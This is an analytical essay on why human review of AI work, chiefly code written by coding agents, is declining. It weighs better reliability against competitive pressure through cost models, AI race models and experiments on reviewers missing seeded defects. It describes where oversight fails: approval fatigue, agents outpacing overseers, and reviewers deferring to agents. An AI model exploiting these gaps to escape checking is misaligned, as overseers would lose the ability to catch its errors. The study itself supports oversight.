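# Why human review of AI is falling: telling competitive pressure from better reliability

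## Two explanations for the same decline

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has written or proposes to do before it takes effect. For example, a lawyer might read an AI-drafted contract before it goes to a client, or a programmer might read AI-written code before it is added to a product. Most measurements of human review come from software, because programmers' tools record who checked what and when, and they show a decline in at least some places. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that the share of code changes checked by at least one person at one mid-sized software company fell from 89% to 68% as AI came to write most of the code.

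One explanation is that AI systems make fewer errors than they used to. Reviewers find fewer problems, so the firm sensibly spends the hours on something else. This is a reliability-driven decline. The other explanation is competitive pressure. A firm that reviews everything ships its product later than a firm that does not, so when one firm cuts review, its rivals follow, whether or not errors have become rarer. If they also fail to restore review when errors rise again, the result is a competitive ratchet. Either process would produce the same downward trend in human review.

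The two explanations call for different responses. If review is falling because AI has become more reliable, no response is needed, and a rule restoring reviewers' old workload would take up a great deal of skilled time while adding very little safety. If competitive pressure is the cause, a firm that sees the danger and restores review on its own will still fall behind its competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar problem in an economic model of firms that replace workers with AI. In the model, automating is each firm's best move whatever the others do, so each has an incentive to break any voluntary agreement to hold back. The model is about layoffs, and it applies to review only if an individual firm gains more from skipping the check than it loses from the errors it lets through.

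Where that condition holds, a remedy would probably have to bind all the rivals at once. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question an AI developer's staff to find out whether they understand the work they have accepted. They expect that competition could gradually weaken such audits, and they consider an outside mandate on all the competing developers the strongest protection.

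### How a code change gets checked

A software product is built from a codebase, a large shared collection of text files that tell computers what to do. A programmer who wants to change it usually edits a separate copy and then submits a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would be removed and which added. A colleague reads the proposal, sometimes comments on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for changes. The colleague can approve it without commenting. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared version, and the change can then reach users. If it causes problems, a programmer can submit a revert, a new change that undoes it. Researchers count reverts as a sign of faulty changes, but the count is a rough measure because programmers fix many faults without reverting anything and don't notice others.

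Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps with little direction, now write whole pull requests. Other AI systems read pull requests and comment on them. A check by an AI system or an ordinary program is automated review and does not count as human review, however thorough it is.

How much a reviewer contributes depends on two rates. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that contain an error before review. The detection rate is the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose AI writes 1,000 pull requests and 50 are faulty, an error rate of 5%. If reviewers look at every pull request and catch 30 of the faulty ones, the detection rate is 60%. The other 20 are escaped errors, which take effect because no check caught them.

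Now suppose that a year later the same reviewers catch only 15 errors in another 1,000 pull requests. If the error rate has halved, 10 of 25 errors escaped, and the firm has a decent argument for reviewing less. But the error rate may be unchanged, and tired reviewers may be catching 30% of errors instead of 60%, in which case 35 escaped. The firm counts 15 caught errors either way, which is the main reason a falling count is weak evidence for either explanation. Some researchers therefore hide known errors, called seeded errors, among real items to measure the detection rate directly.

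AI systems can make errors less often and still produce more of them in total if they do more work. If the firm's AI systems go on to write 10,000 pull requests with an error rate of 1%, 100 will be faulty, twice as many as at the start, even though each review is much less likely to find an error. The marginal value of review is the average loss that reviewing one more item would prevent. It depends on the error rate, the share of errors reviewers catch, and the damage an escaped error does. Because it is measured per item, it can fall while the total damage from escaped errors grows. "AI makes fewer errors" can therefore mean fewer per item or fewer in total, and the reliability explanation needs the first meaning.

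### What "less oversight" can mean

People use the phrase "human review of AI is falling" for several changes that need not happen together. The easiest to count is review coverage, the share of items that at least one person other than the author has checked. But coverage is harder to define when the author is an agent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at public projects and found that whether agent-written pull requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer or, in effect, as the author. Coverage is also not falling everywhere. In the same projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed dropped from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026.

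Review depth is how closely a reviewer examined an item, and it can fall while coverage stays the same. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, coverage held near 80% for pull requests with no detected AI use, while human comments per line of code fell to roughly half their early-2024 level. But comments are an imperfect measure of depth. A reviewer who reads every line of a clean change and has no objection leaves no comment, just like one who approves it unread, so a lower error rate would reduce comments even if reviewers read just as closely.

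Reviewers also differ in whether they can stop the AI system or undo what it has done. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. These give a person very different amounts of control. Someone who audits last week's work can have a merged change reverted, but cannot make a password it leaked secret again. Someone who watches a live feed without a stop button can see what the system is doing but cannot stop it.

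A firm can reduce this power without any visible change in its pull-request records by lengthening the list of actions its AI systems may take without approval. People then review fewer kinds of decision, but they scrutinize those as closely as before. Partly for this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies regularly record these permission lists.

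### Overload, replacement, and reviews that caught little

If a firm's agents triple its code output and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers have to check a smaller share of the code or check it less thoroughly. This is true even if the error rate has not changed and the firm has no competitors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster, and on a larger scale, than their human overseers can follow.

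Overload is hard to separate from competitive pressure because a firm could always slow its agents down to the speed at which people read. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* quotes two people who emphasize different causes. Saoud Khalifah, who runs a startup that sells AI verification, says agents change thousands of lines at once, which a person would need weeks to read, and that this delay would cancel the productivity gain. Darren Meyer, a security researcher at Checkmarx, blames pressure from the market, management and investors to ship faster. They could both be right about the same firm. Its reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume of code, while pressure to ship keeps the firm from reducing that volume.

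Human coverage can also fall through replacement, when automated review takes over work that people used to do, though the total amount of checking may hold steady or grow. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, automated agents did much of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent instead of independently checking its code. Whether replacement is a loss depends on how the automated reviewer's detection rate compares with the human one, and on whether the two miss the same errors. The fall in human coverage is not enough to tell whether a firm switched because the automated check is better or because it is quick and the firm's rivals are quick too.

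Another possibility is that human review only ever caught a small share of errors, in which case dropping it loses little, however many errors the AI system makes. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has long asked users for permission before it runs commands, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. The company takes this as a hint that approval has become a habit, but grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Habitual approval would suggest a low detection rate, while safe commands would suggest a low error rate, and the 97% figure is compatible with any mixture of the two. Anthropic also writes that automated checks matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, which is an argument for replacing manual review, though it comes from the company that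 sells the product.

A low detection rate looks like good reliability because reviewers find few errors in both cases. But when the detection rate is low, the errors are still there, so the sensible response is a better check, whereas good reliability might justify no check. It also matters when the detection rate became low. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. A reviewer worn down by hundreds of requests may once have been a good one. In that case, the low detection rate results from overload and is weak evidence of how well people can review under better conditions.

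These causes can operate together. Chan and colleagues usefully distinguish the oversight a process needs from the oversight it gets. Fewer errors per item reduce the need, while cost, time pressure and negligence reduce the oversight actually done. Both can fall in the same firm in the same year, and safety depends on the gap between them. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed to a particular decline.

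The decline may not divide neatly into a percentage for each cause. Suppose a firm cuts review only when its models are good enough for the cut to look safe and a rival is fast enough for the cut to look necessary. If either condition had been missing, the firm would not have cut review, so each cause accounts for the whole decline and the shares add up to 200%. One can still ask how much review the firm would be doing if the error rate had not changed and, separately, how much it would be doing if its rivals had kept reviewing.

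### What counts as a ratchet

A ratchet is a wheel that can turn in only one direction. Someone who describes falling review as a competitive ratchet is making two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that competition caused the fall, meaning that firms cut review because their rivals had cut it and would otherwise have kept more. The second is that the fall does not reverse, so review stays down even when errors become more common again.

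Either claim can be true without the other. If firms cut review to keep up with each other and then restore it after a run of expensive failures, competition caused the decline but did not make it permanent. People may have been harmed in the meantime, but the firms corrected themselves without a rule. A firm may also cut review for the good reason that its AI systems have improved, then fail to restore it when harder tasks bring the errors back. Lost skill would be enough to cause this, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that overseers may in time lose the knowledge their job requires. A rule that binds competitors would do little for such a firm, which mainly needs people who can still read the code.

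Competition is also only one source of pressure to review less. A chief executive can set an aggressive output target in a company with no serious rivals, and engineers can skip reviews because reviewing is dull. Even when rivals make the same change, competition may not be the cause. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has also handed approvals to an automated classifier, which blocks around 4% of the actions it examines. One company may have felt it had to match the other, or classifiers of this kind may have become good enough for both at about the same time. To know which, we would need to know what either company would have done if the other had kept asking its users for approval.

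Observers can tell whether a firm will restore human review only when errors rise. While error rates are falling, a firm caught in a ratchet and a firm that would bring its reviewers back as soon as problems appeared both review a little less each quarter.

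## What formal models predict

A firm that cares only about its own costs can decide whether to review by comparing two amounts. Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate, L the loss from one escaped error and c the cost of reviewing one item. Without review, errors cost the firm p × L per item on average. With review, the firm pays c and still loses money on the errors that the reviewer misses, so its cost per item is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

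p × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the marginal value of review. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch half of all errors, an escaped error costs $4,000 and a review costs $40. Review then prevents a loss of p × $2,000 per item, which equals its cost when p is 2%, so the firm should review only when p is above 2%.

This threshold moves when the other quantities change. If tired reviewers catch a quarter of the errors instead of half, it doubles to 4%. A firm with an error rate of 3% would then save money by dropping review, even though its AI systems had not improved. The damage per error matters just as much. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the firm responds by giving its agents work in which a mistake costs $12,000. Review now prevents $60 of losses per item, up from $40, so the firm has more reason to review than before.

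A low average error rate can also hide changes that are still worth reviewing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 code changes are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 200 touch delicate parts of the product and have an error rate of 5%. The average is 1.4%, which is below the threshold, but a firm that stopped reviewing everything would lose $60 on each of the 200 delicate changes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how one organisation should divide work between people and AI. The best policy in the paper automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. A firm that cuts review because its AI has improved should therefore cut it more where the AI is reliable than where it still makes frequent errors.

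### Adding a rival

Now suppose the firm has an identical rival. If both review, or neither does, they ship equally fast and neither takes business from the other. If only one reviews, it loses business worth $80 per item to the faster firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same risk for AI developers, who can lose market share to less cautious competitors when they delay a release for more testing. This supports the assumption that the slower firm loses business, but the report does not estimate how much, and the model's predictions depend heavily on the amount.

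At an error rate of 5%, one firm's cost per item looks like this:

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | $140 | $220 |
| **Firm skips review** | $120 | $200 |

A firm that reviews spends $40 on review and loses $100 to escaped errors, while a firm that skips review loses $200 to errors. If only one firm skips, it gains $80 and its rival loses $80, so the skipper's total cost is $120 and the reviewer's is $220. Each firm therefore saves $20 by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both skip and pay $200 each, but they would have paid only $140 each if both had reviewed, so both would prefer a binding agreement that requires review.

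At an error rate of 1%, each firm pays $60 if both review and $40 if neither does. Skipping review is again better for each firm whatever its rival does, but this time neither firm would want the agreement.

Two competing firms that have stopped reviewing look the same from outside, whether the cause is competitive pressure or better reliability. An agreement test distinguishes the two cases by asking whether the rivals would accept a rule that bound all of them to review. If they would, competition is keeping review below the level the firms themselves would choose; otherwise, they have stopped because review is no longer worthwhile. Nobody can run this test directly on a whole industry, but commitments that depend on what rivals do are a fairly close substitute.

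A firm with a rival reviews only if p × d × L > c + b, where b is the business at stake. With b at $80, the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. Competition changes the outcome only between 2% and 6%, where review would save both firms money but neither does it. Below 2%, the firms would skip review even without competition, and above 6% they review despite it.

The business at stake is also likely to change as AI improves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest step limits the speed of a whole process, to AI research. Once machines do most of the work, the remaining human steps become bottlenecks, and the disadvantage of keeping them grows. Suppose writing a code change takes ten hours and reviewing it takes two. Skipping review makes the firm 1.2 times as fast. If AI cuts the writing to two hours, skipping review makes the firm twice as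 fast. The same improvement in AI can therefore lower p and raise b, in which case both explanations predict that review will fall, and a chart showing error rates and review declining together would do little to distinguish them.

The value of b can also be negative. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells to competing firms, which bear costs when the AI is unsafe and will pay more for safer AI. In that model, competition among the buyers generally raises investment in safety. In the review example, if customers could see which firm reviewed its work and moved $20 of business per item to that firm, the threshold would fall to 1%. Firms would then review some items on which the check cost more than it saved. Competition reduces review only where customers respond more to delay than to errors.

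### Why falling losses do not justify a cut

Suppose two firms each have an error rate of 5% and customers who don't mind waiting, so both firms review. The error rate then falls to 2.25%, customers start switching to whichever firm is faster, and both firms stop reviewing. Each firm's losses from uncaught errors fall from $100 to $90 per item. An executive could truthfully say that losses from errors had fallen since the firm stopped reviewing.

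The cut still left the firms jointly worse off. At 2.25%, review would have prevented $45 of losses for $40, bringing each firm's total cost to $85 per item instead of $90. The AI had improved enough to hide the effect of dropping review. A falling incident rate therefore does not prove that the cut was justified, because it needs to be compared with the rate if the firms had kept reviewing.

In this example, competition would have ended review even if the error rate had stayed at 5%. With a different starting point, review ends only if there is both competition and better reliability. Suppose $80 was at stake all along and the error rate began at 7%. Both firms review at first, because review prevents $140 of losses per item and skipping it is worth only $120. They stop when the error rate falls to 2.25%. Each firm would still review at that rate if it had no rival, and both would still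 review if the error rate had stayed at 7%. The decline can't be divided into a percentage for each cause, but the agreement test still has a definite result, because at 2.25% both firms would accept a rule requiring review.

### Why review might not come back

Nothing in the model so far makes the cut in review permanent. If harder tasks push the error rate back up to 7%, review becomes each firm's best choice again and both resume it. Because of competition, they wait until the error rate reaches 6% instead of 2%, and this delay may do a good deal of damage.

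The cut in review lasts only if restarting review is harder than continuing it. The simplest possible reason is the cost of rebuilding, since a firm that has broken up its review team must hire and train people and teach them the codebase. Suppose this comes to $60 per item when spread over the items the firm expects to review. The firm then restarts only if p × $2,000 exceeds $40 + $80 + $60, which means p must be above 9%. It stopped reviewing when p fell to 6%. Between 6% and 9%, the firm reviews only if it was already reviewing.

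A firm with no rival has the same problem at lower thresholds, stopping at 2% and restarting at 5%. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models a manager with no competitors who switches between costly, more reliable work with human help and cheap, autonomous work by an AI. A charge for each switch discourages going back and forth.

Rebuilding costs can also make the agreement test misleading. At an error rate of 4%, two firms that still had review teams would accept a rule to keep them, because review prevents $80 of losses for $40. Two firms that had dismantled their teams would refuse a rule to restart review, because preventing the same $80 of losses would now cost $100. Their refusal would seem to support the reliability explanation even if competition had caused the original cut. A fair test would therefore consider whether the firms would have accepted a rule to keep review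 before they cut it.

Human reviewing skill may become harder to rebuild as AI improves. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people maintain their skill partly by dealing with the AI's failures. As failures become rarer, people must handle a larger share of cases themselves to stay equally skilled, and that share approaches 100% as the failure rate approaches zero. A radiology department with a good AI system would have to let its radiologists read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from it, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats the ability to check AI output as a public good, so anyone who lets the skill lapse bears only part of the resulting loss. If many firms cut review at once, there may later be few experienced reviewers left to hire.

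Competition can also produce stickiness without any rebuilding cost. Suppose that being the only firm to review loses $120 of business per item, while being the only firm to skip still gains $80. (The other $40 might go to a third supplier.) At an error rate of 7%, if a firm's rival reviews, reviewing costs the firm $180 per item and skipping costs $200, so it reviews. If the rival skips, reviewing costs $300 and skipping costs $280, so it skips. Two firms that were already reviewing will therefore continue, but two that stopped when errors were rare will not restart until the error rate passes 8%. This is the clearest case of a competitive ratchet, since each firm keeps skipping only because the other does. It is also the only version of the example in which a firm cuts review because its rival did, since with $80 on both sides a firm that skipped would have done so whatever its rival chose.

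A firm may also fail to notice that errors have risen. Once it stops reviewing the AI's work, it no longer counts the errors reviewers would have caught, so it learns about a higher error rate only from errors that cause trouble.

### The value of speed to customers

So far we have treated the $80 as a transfer, in which one firm gains what the other loses. But customers may switch to the faster firm because getting the product sooner is useful to them. In that case, part of the $80 is a real benefit, and a rule that slows both firms eliminates it.

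Suppose speed is worth $30 per item to customers. If firms can charge for it, each earns $30 more per item when both skip review. They would then accept a rule requiring review only if it prevented more than $70 of losses per item, which happens at error rates above 3.5%. The agreement test counts the value of speed correctly in this case because the firms themselves would lose it. If customers keep the benefit, the firms ignore it and accept a rule at error rates above 2%. At 3%, such a rule would save the firms $20 per item and cost their customers $30. Rivals who agree to slow down at their customers' expense are behaving like a cartel, even if they call the agreement a safety measure. If speed were worth the full $80 to customers, review would be worth its total cost only at error rates above 6%. Competition already produces that threshold, so there would be nothing to correct.

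Firms can also leave out losses that fall on others when they decide how much to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. If each escaped error cost outsiders another $4,000, review would be worth its cost to society at error rates of 1% or more, but the firms would reject a rule requiring it at any rate below 2%. A monopolist that ignores harm to outsiders also reviews too little, so this shortfall can occur without competition. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a term for the share of the loss that a company using AI bears itself, its "skin in the game".

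The agreement test can therefore show whether competition keeps review below the level firms want, but that level may be too high or too low for everyone else.

### Models of races to build AI

A larger group of models describes developers racing to build powerful AI. Few include anything like a person reading a code change, so applying them to review takes care. A model cannot represent a decline in review caused by better reliability if its AI becomes safer only through the developer's caution, and it cannot show whether a cut in review would last if each developer makes only one choice.

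*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each have a random capability between 0 and μ and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

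When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth its safety level times e more than losing to another team, because that is the chance of success multiplied by how much the team cares who succeeds. Against this, the cut adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team wins anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

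safety = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings them back to full safety. Information makes things worse: if each of two fully hostile teams learns its own capability before choosing, the chance of disaster goes from a half to two-thirds.

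Safety in this model depends only on the teams' choices, and each team chooses once. Armstrong and colleagues mention a "ratchet effect", in which teams reduce their precautions a little at a time in response to one another, but this describes how the teams reach the equilibrium. Nothing in the model would keep safety that low if enmity fell or some teams dropped out. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes, without a formal model, how companies in such a race might cut safety until even winning was barely worth it.

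Later models add rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams divide a market in each round in proportion to their speed. If an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as its only competitor, the safe team gets 40% of the market and also pays for its precautions. But the unsafe team may be found out, in which case customers abandon it for that round and the safe team gets the whole market. The sign of b therefore depends on how easily customers can discover careless work. A closely related model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a fixed probability of disaster for a team that ignores safety throughout. Teams can respond to each other over time, but the technology does not become more reliable as they play.

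In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race like this in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, which is hard to explain with any model in which people weigh speed against risk. They did respond to their opponents, and were more likely to choose an unsafe move just after the opponent had chosen one and more likely to switch back to safe moves after the opponent had played safe.

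This looks more like players copying their opponents' moves in both directions than like a ratchet. The researchers examined the effect of opponents' moves only after their planned comparisons found nothing, so that effect needs a new test. The players also had no review team to rebuild, and the need to rebuild one is the main reason to expect a cut to last.

In other models, the technology becomes safer with time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines which of two players will move early to avoid coming second when safety improves at a fixed rate as they wait. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also lets two firms change how fast they develop at any moment, including by pausing and starting again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety,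 both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

Fudenberg and Koh find that constant racing is an equilibrium unless risk is high, and lasting restraint is an equilibrium unless risk is low. In the middle range, both are possible. This resembles the review example, in which firms skip review below 2%, review above 6%, and face a conflict between individual and joint interest in between. But firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model do not have to race. In one of their numerical cases, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The firm races too, because this earns it slightly more (0.3448 per unit of its starting profit) than slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing (0.3396). If it expected the rival to hold back after catching up, it would slow down.

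They also prove a result close to the agreement test. If the maximum risk of disaster is low enough, two firms starting level with safety can sustain permanent restraint if and only if each prefers it to a permanent race. Each firm holds back because the other will race forever if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to review when firms meet repeatedly. At an error rate of 5%, a firm that secretly stops reviewing saves $20 per item until its rival notices and stops too, after which it pays $60 more per item than before. Patient rivals could therefore keep up review without a regulator. But if one lapses, carrying out the threat creates a ratchet, because review never resumes.

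The threat works only if rivals can see the behavior they would punish. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in part of the range, restraint breaks down if firms can hide new capabilities for too long before releasing them. Cuts in review are probably easier to hide than new models, since a competitor can see how often a firm ships but not how closely its staff read the code. Visibility is not enough if firms do not respond to one another over time. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, every firm can see how automation reduces overall spending, yet none holds back.

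Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. In the model, three AI developers divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates, so a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. In the main scenario, developers who race get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

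The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusts the strength of competition until racing developers choose the research spending he assumed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether competition is that strong. Each developer also picks one level of research for the whole period, so the model cannot show whether anyone would slow down again after speeding up.

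Gan's attempt to separate the causes of racing is still useful. In his model, developers race because each wants to beat the others and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. He compares racing with a common rule that sets a slower pace to maximise the developers' joint payoff. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the two. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, and for 44% in a scenario with a lower starting risk. The order matters because a developer that ignores most of the danger puts too much weight on every benefit of speed, including winning. Estimates of how much competition has reduced human review would have the same problem. Gan also finds that when one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so a single firm's restraint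 achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Like the agreement test, his common rule leaves out the interests of customers and everyone else.

### The rising price of attention

All the review calculations above assume that the firm can buy a 50% detection rate for $40. In practice it buys an employee's time and cannot easily see how closely that employee reads. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, have modelled this problem. Wharton summarises their result as a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a firm has to pay more to keep people alert to an AI system's errors as the system becomes more reliable. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon explains that workers can work out that careful inspection is unlikely to find anything, so they put less effort into inspecting.

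Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate the argument more generally in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, and the numbers from the review example illustrate it. Suppose reading an item closely takes $2 worth of a reviewer's effort, approving it unread takes none, and the firm pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. Close reading changes the result only if the AI made an error and the reviewer catches it, which happens in a share p × d of items. To make close reading worthwhile, the bonus must therefore be at least $2 / (p × d). At an error rate of 5% that is $80, and since almost every item ends up correct, the firm pays about $78 per item to prevent $100 of losses. At 1% the bonus is $400, and the firm pays about $398 per item to prevent $20 of losses.

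If this bonus replaces the $40 fee, a firm with no rival should give up review at an error rate of about 4.4% instead of 2%. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p with a simple bonus and reviewers who do not mind risk. Under more elaborate schemes, the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer, as long as pay depends only on whether the final items are correct. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in investment work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the employee shirks, so employers have to pay more to prevent shirking.

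This complicates the reliability explanation. At an error rate of 3%, review would be worth $40 but not the $131 that the firm would have to pay for real attention. Review would fall after the AI improved, even without competitors, and rivals would refuse a rule requiring them all to pay that amount. Yet some errors would still be worth catching if attention cost less. Wharton lists three ways firms may respond to the paradox. They can hold back from advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. In a firm's records, relying on the AI alone would look the same as deciding that review had become unnecessary.

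How far the paradox applies depends on how firms pay reviewers. Yin and colleagues propose planting seeded errors and rewarding reviewers who catch them. If 5% of items contained one and each catch earned $80, close reading would earn a reviewer $2 per item on average, however rare real errors became. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, and the firm has to spend time making them. A firm could also pay for each confirmed catch of a real error, since code-review tools record who flagged what. At an error rate of 1%, a $400 reward per catch would cost only $2 per item. But a reviewer would earn it only once in 200 items, which may be too rarely to keep anyone attentive, and it would tempt reviewers to report trivial faults. The paradox is therefore a reason to change how firms reward review before concluding that people cannot do it. Only experiments can show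 how closely people read when errors are rare.

### Where the two explanations differ

The percentages in the table below come from the example firm. Nobody knows the exact thresholds in a real market, so the direction of each difference matters more than the number. The table compares better reliability with competition, and costly attention would match parts of both columns. If costly attention were the cause, firms without rivals would also cut review and firms would oppose a common rule, as they would if the cause were better reliability. But a careful check of unreviewed items would still find errors worth catching, as it would if the cause were competition.

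| What to look for | If better reliability caused the cut | If competition caused the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by a careful check of items that nobody reviewed | Too few to repay the cost of review (below 2%) | Enough to repay it (between 2% and 6%) |
| Firms that use the same AI but have no close rival | They cut review about as much | They keep reviewing |
| Delay begins to cost a firm more business while its error rate stays the same | No change in review | Review falls |
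| A rival cuts review while the firm's own error rate stays the same | No change in review | Review may fall, if being the only firm to review is especially costly |
| Which items lose review first | Those where errors are rarest or do least damage | Those where delay loses the most business |
| A proposed rule that binds all rivals to review | Firms oppose it | Firms accept it, though none will review alone |
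| The error rate rises again | Review returns at 2%, or at 5% if it must be rebuilt | Review returns at 6%, or at 9% if it must be rebuilt |

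## Experiments on what reviewers catch

A firm's records usually show how many items its reviewers flagged. Leaving false alarms aside for now, that share is the error rate multiplied by the detection rate, so many combinations of the two produce the same number. Suppose reviewers flagged 4% of items two years ago and flag 1% today. Here are two ways that could have happened:

| | Error rate | Detection rate | Items flagged | Items with an escaped error |
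|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 8% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Today, if the AI improved | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Today, if reviewers catch less | 8% | 12.5% | 1% | 7% |

The share of items that reviewers approve rises from 96% to 99% in both cases, but seven times as many errors escape in the second. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who overrule an AI agent less often over time may be deferring to it more, even if the agent has not improved.

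Seeded errors can separate the two cases. Suppose the firm hides 200 known errors among its items and reviewers catch 25 of them, a detection rate of about 12.5%. Since reviewers flag 1% of the real items, the real error rate must be about 8%. A sample of 200 leaves a margin of roughly five percentage points on the detection rate, so the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 13%, which is imprecise but rules out 2%.

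The calculation works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the firm plants obvious mistakes and reviewers catch half, it will conclude that its AI has an error rate of 2% when the true figure may be 8%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that determine whether error detection works: how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how effective the available interventions are. A detection rate from one test may therefore be quite different with other reviewers or other errors.

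### Checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors seeded in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in which the agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

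In one task, the agent had to write a program that kept a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not reveal it.

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those they did something generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed, so a firm would learn little by asking its reviewers whether they were sure.

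Counting reviewers' visible actions may not help much either. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed one. Those who fixed a defect also took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

The average was 39%, but results varied widely between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one, so a different six tasks could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

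*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how people check the work of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps and summarises them. When they asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. To make the agent's work easier to inspect, the researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. This is a reason not to assume that faster review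 is more accurate, though 12 people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

### Attention and reliable machines

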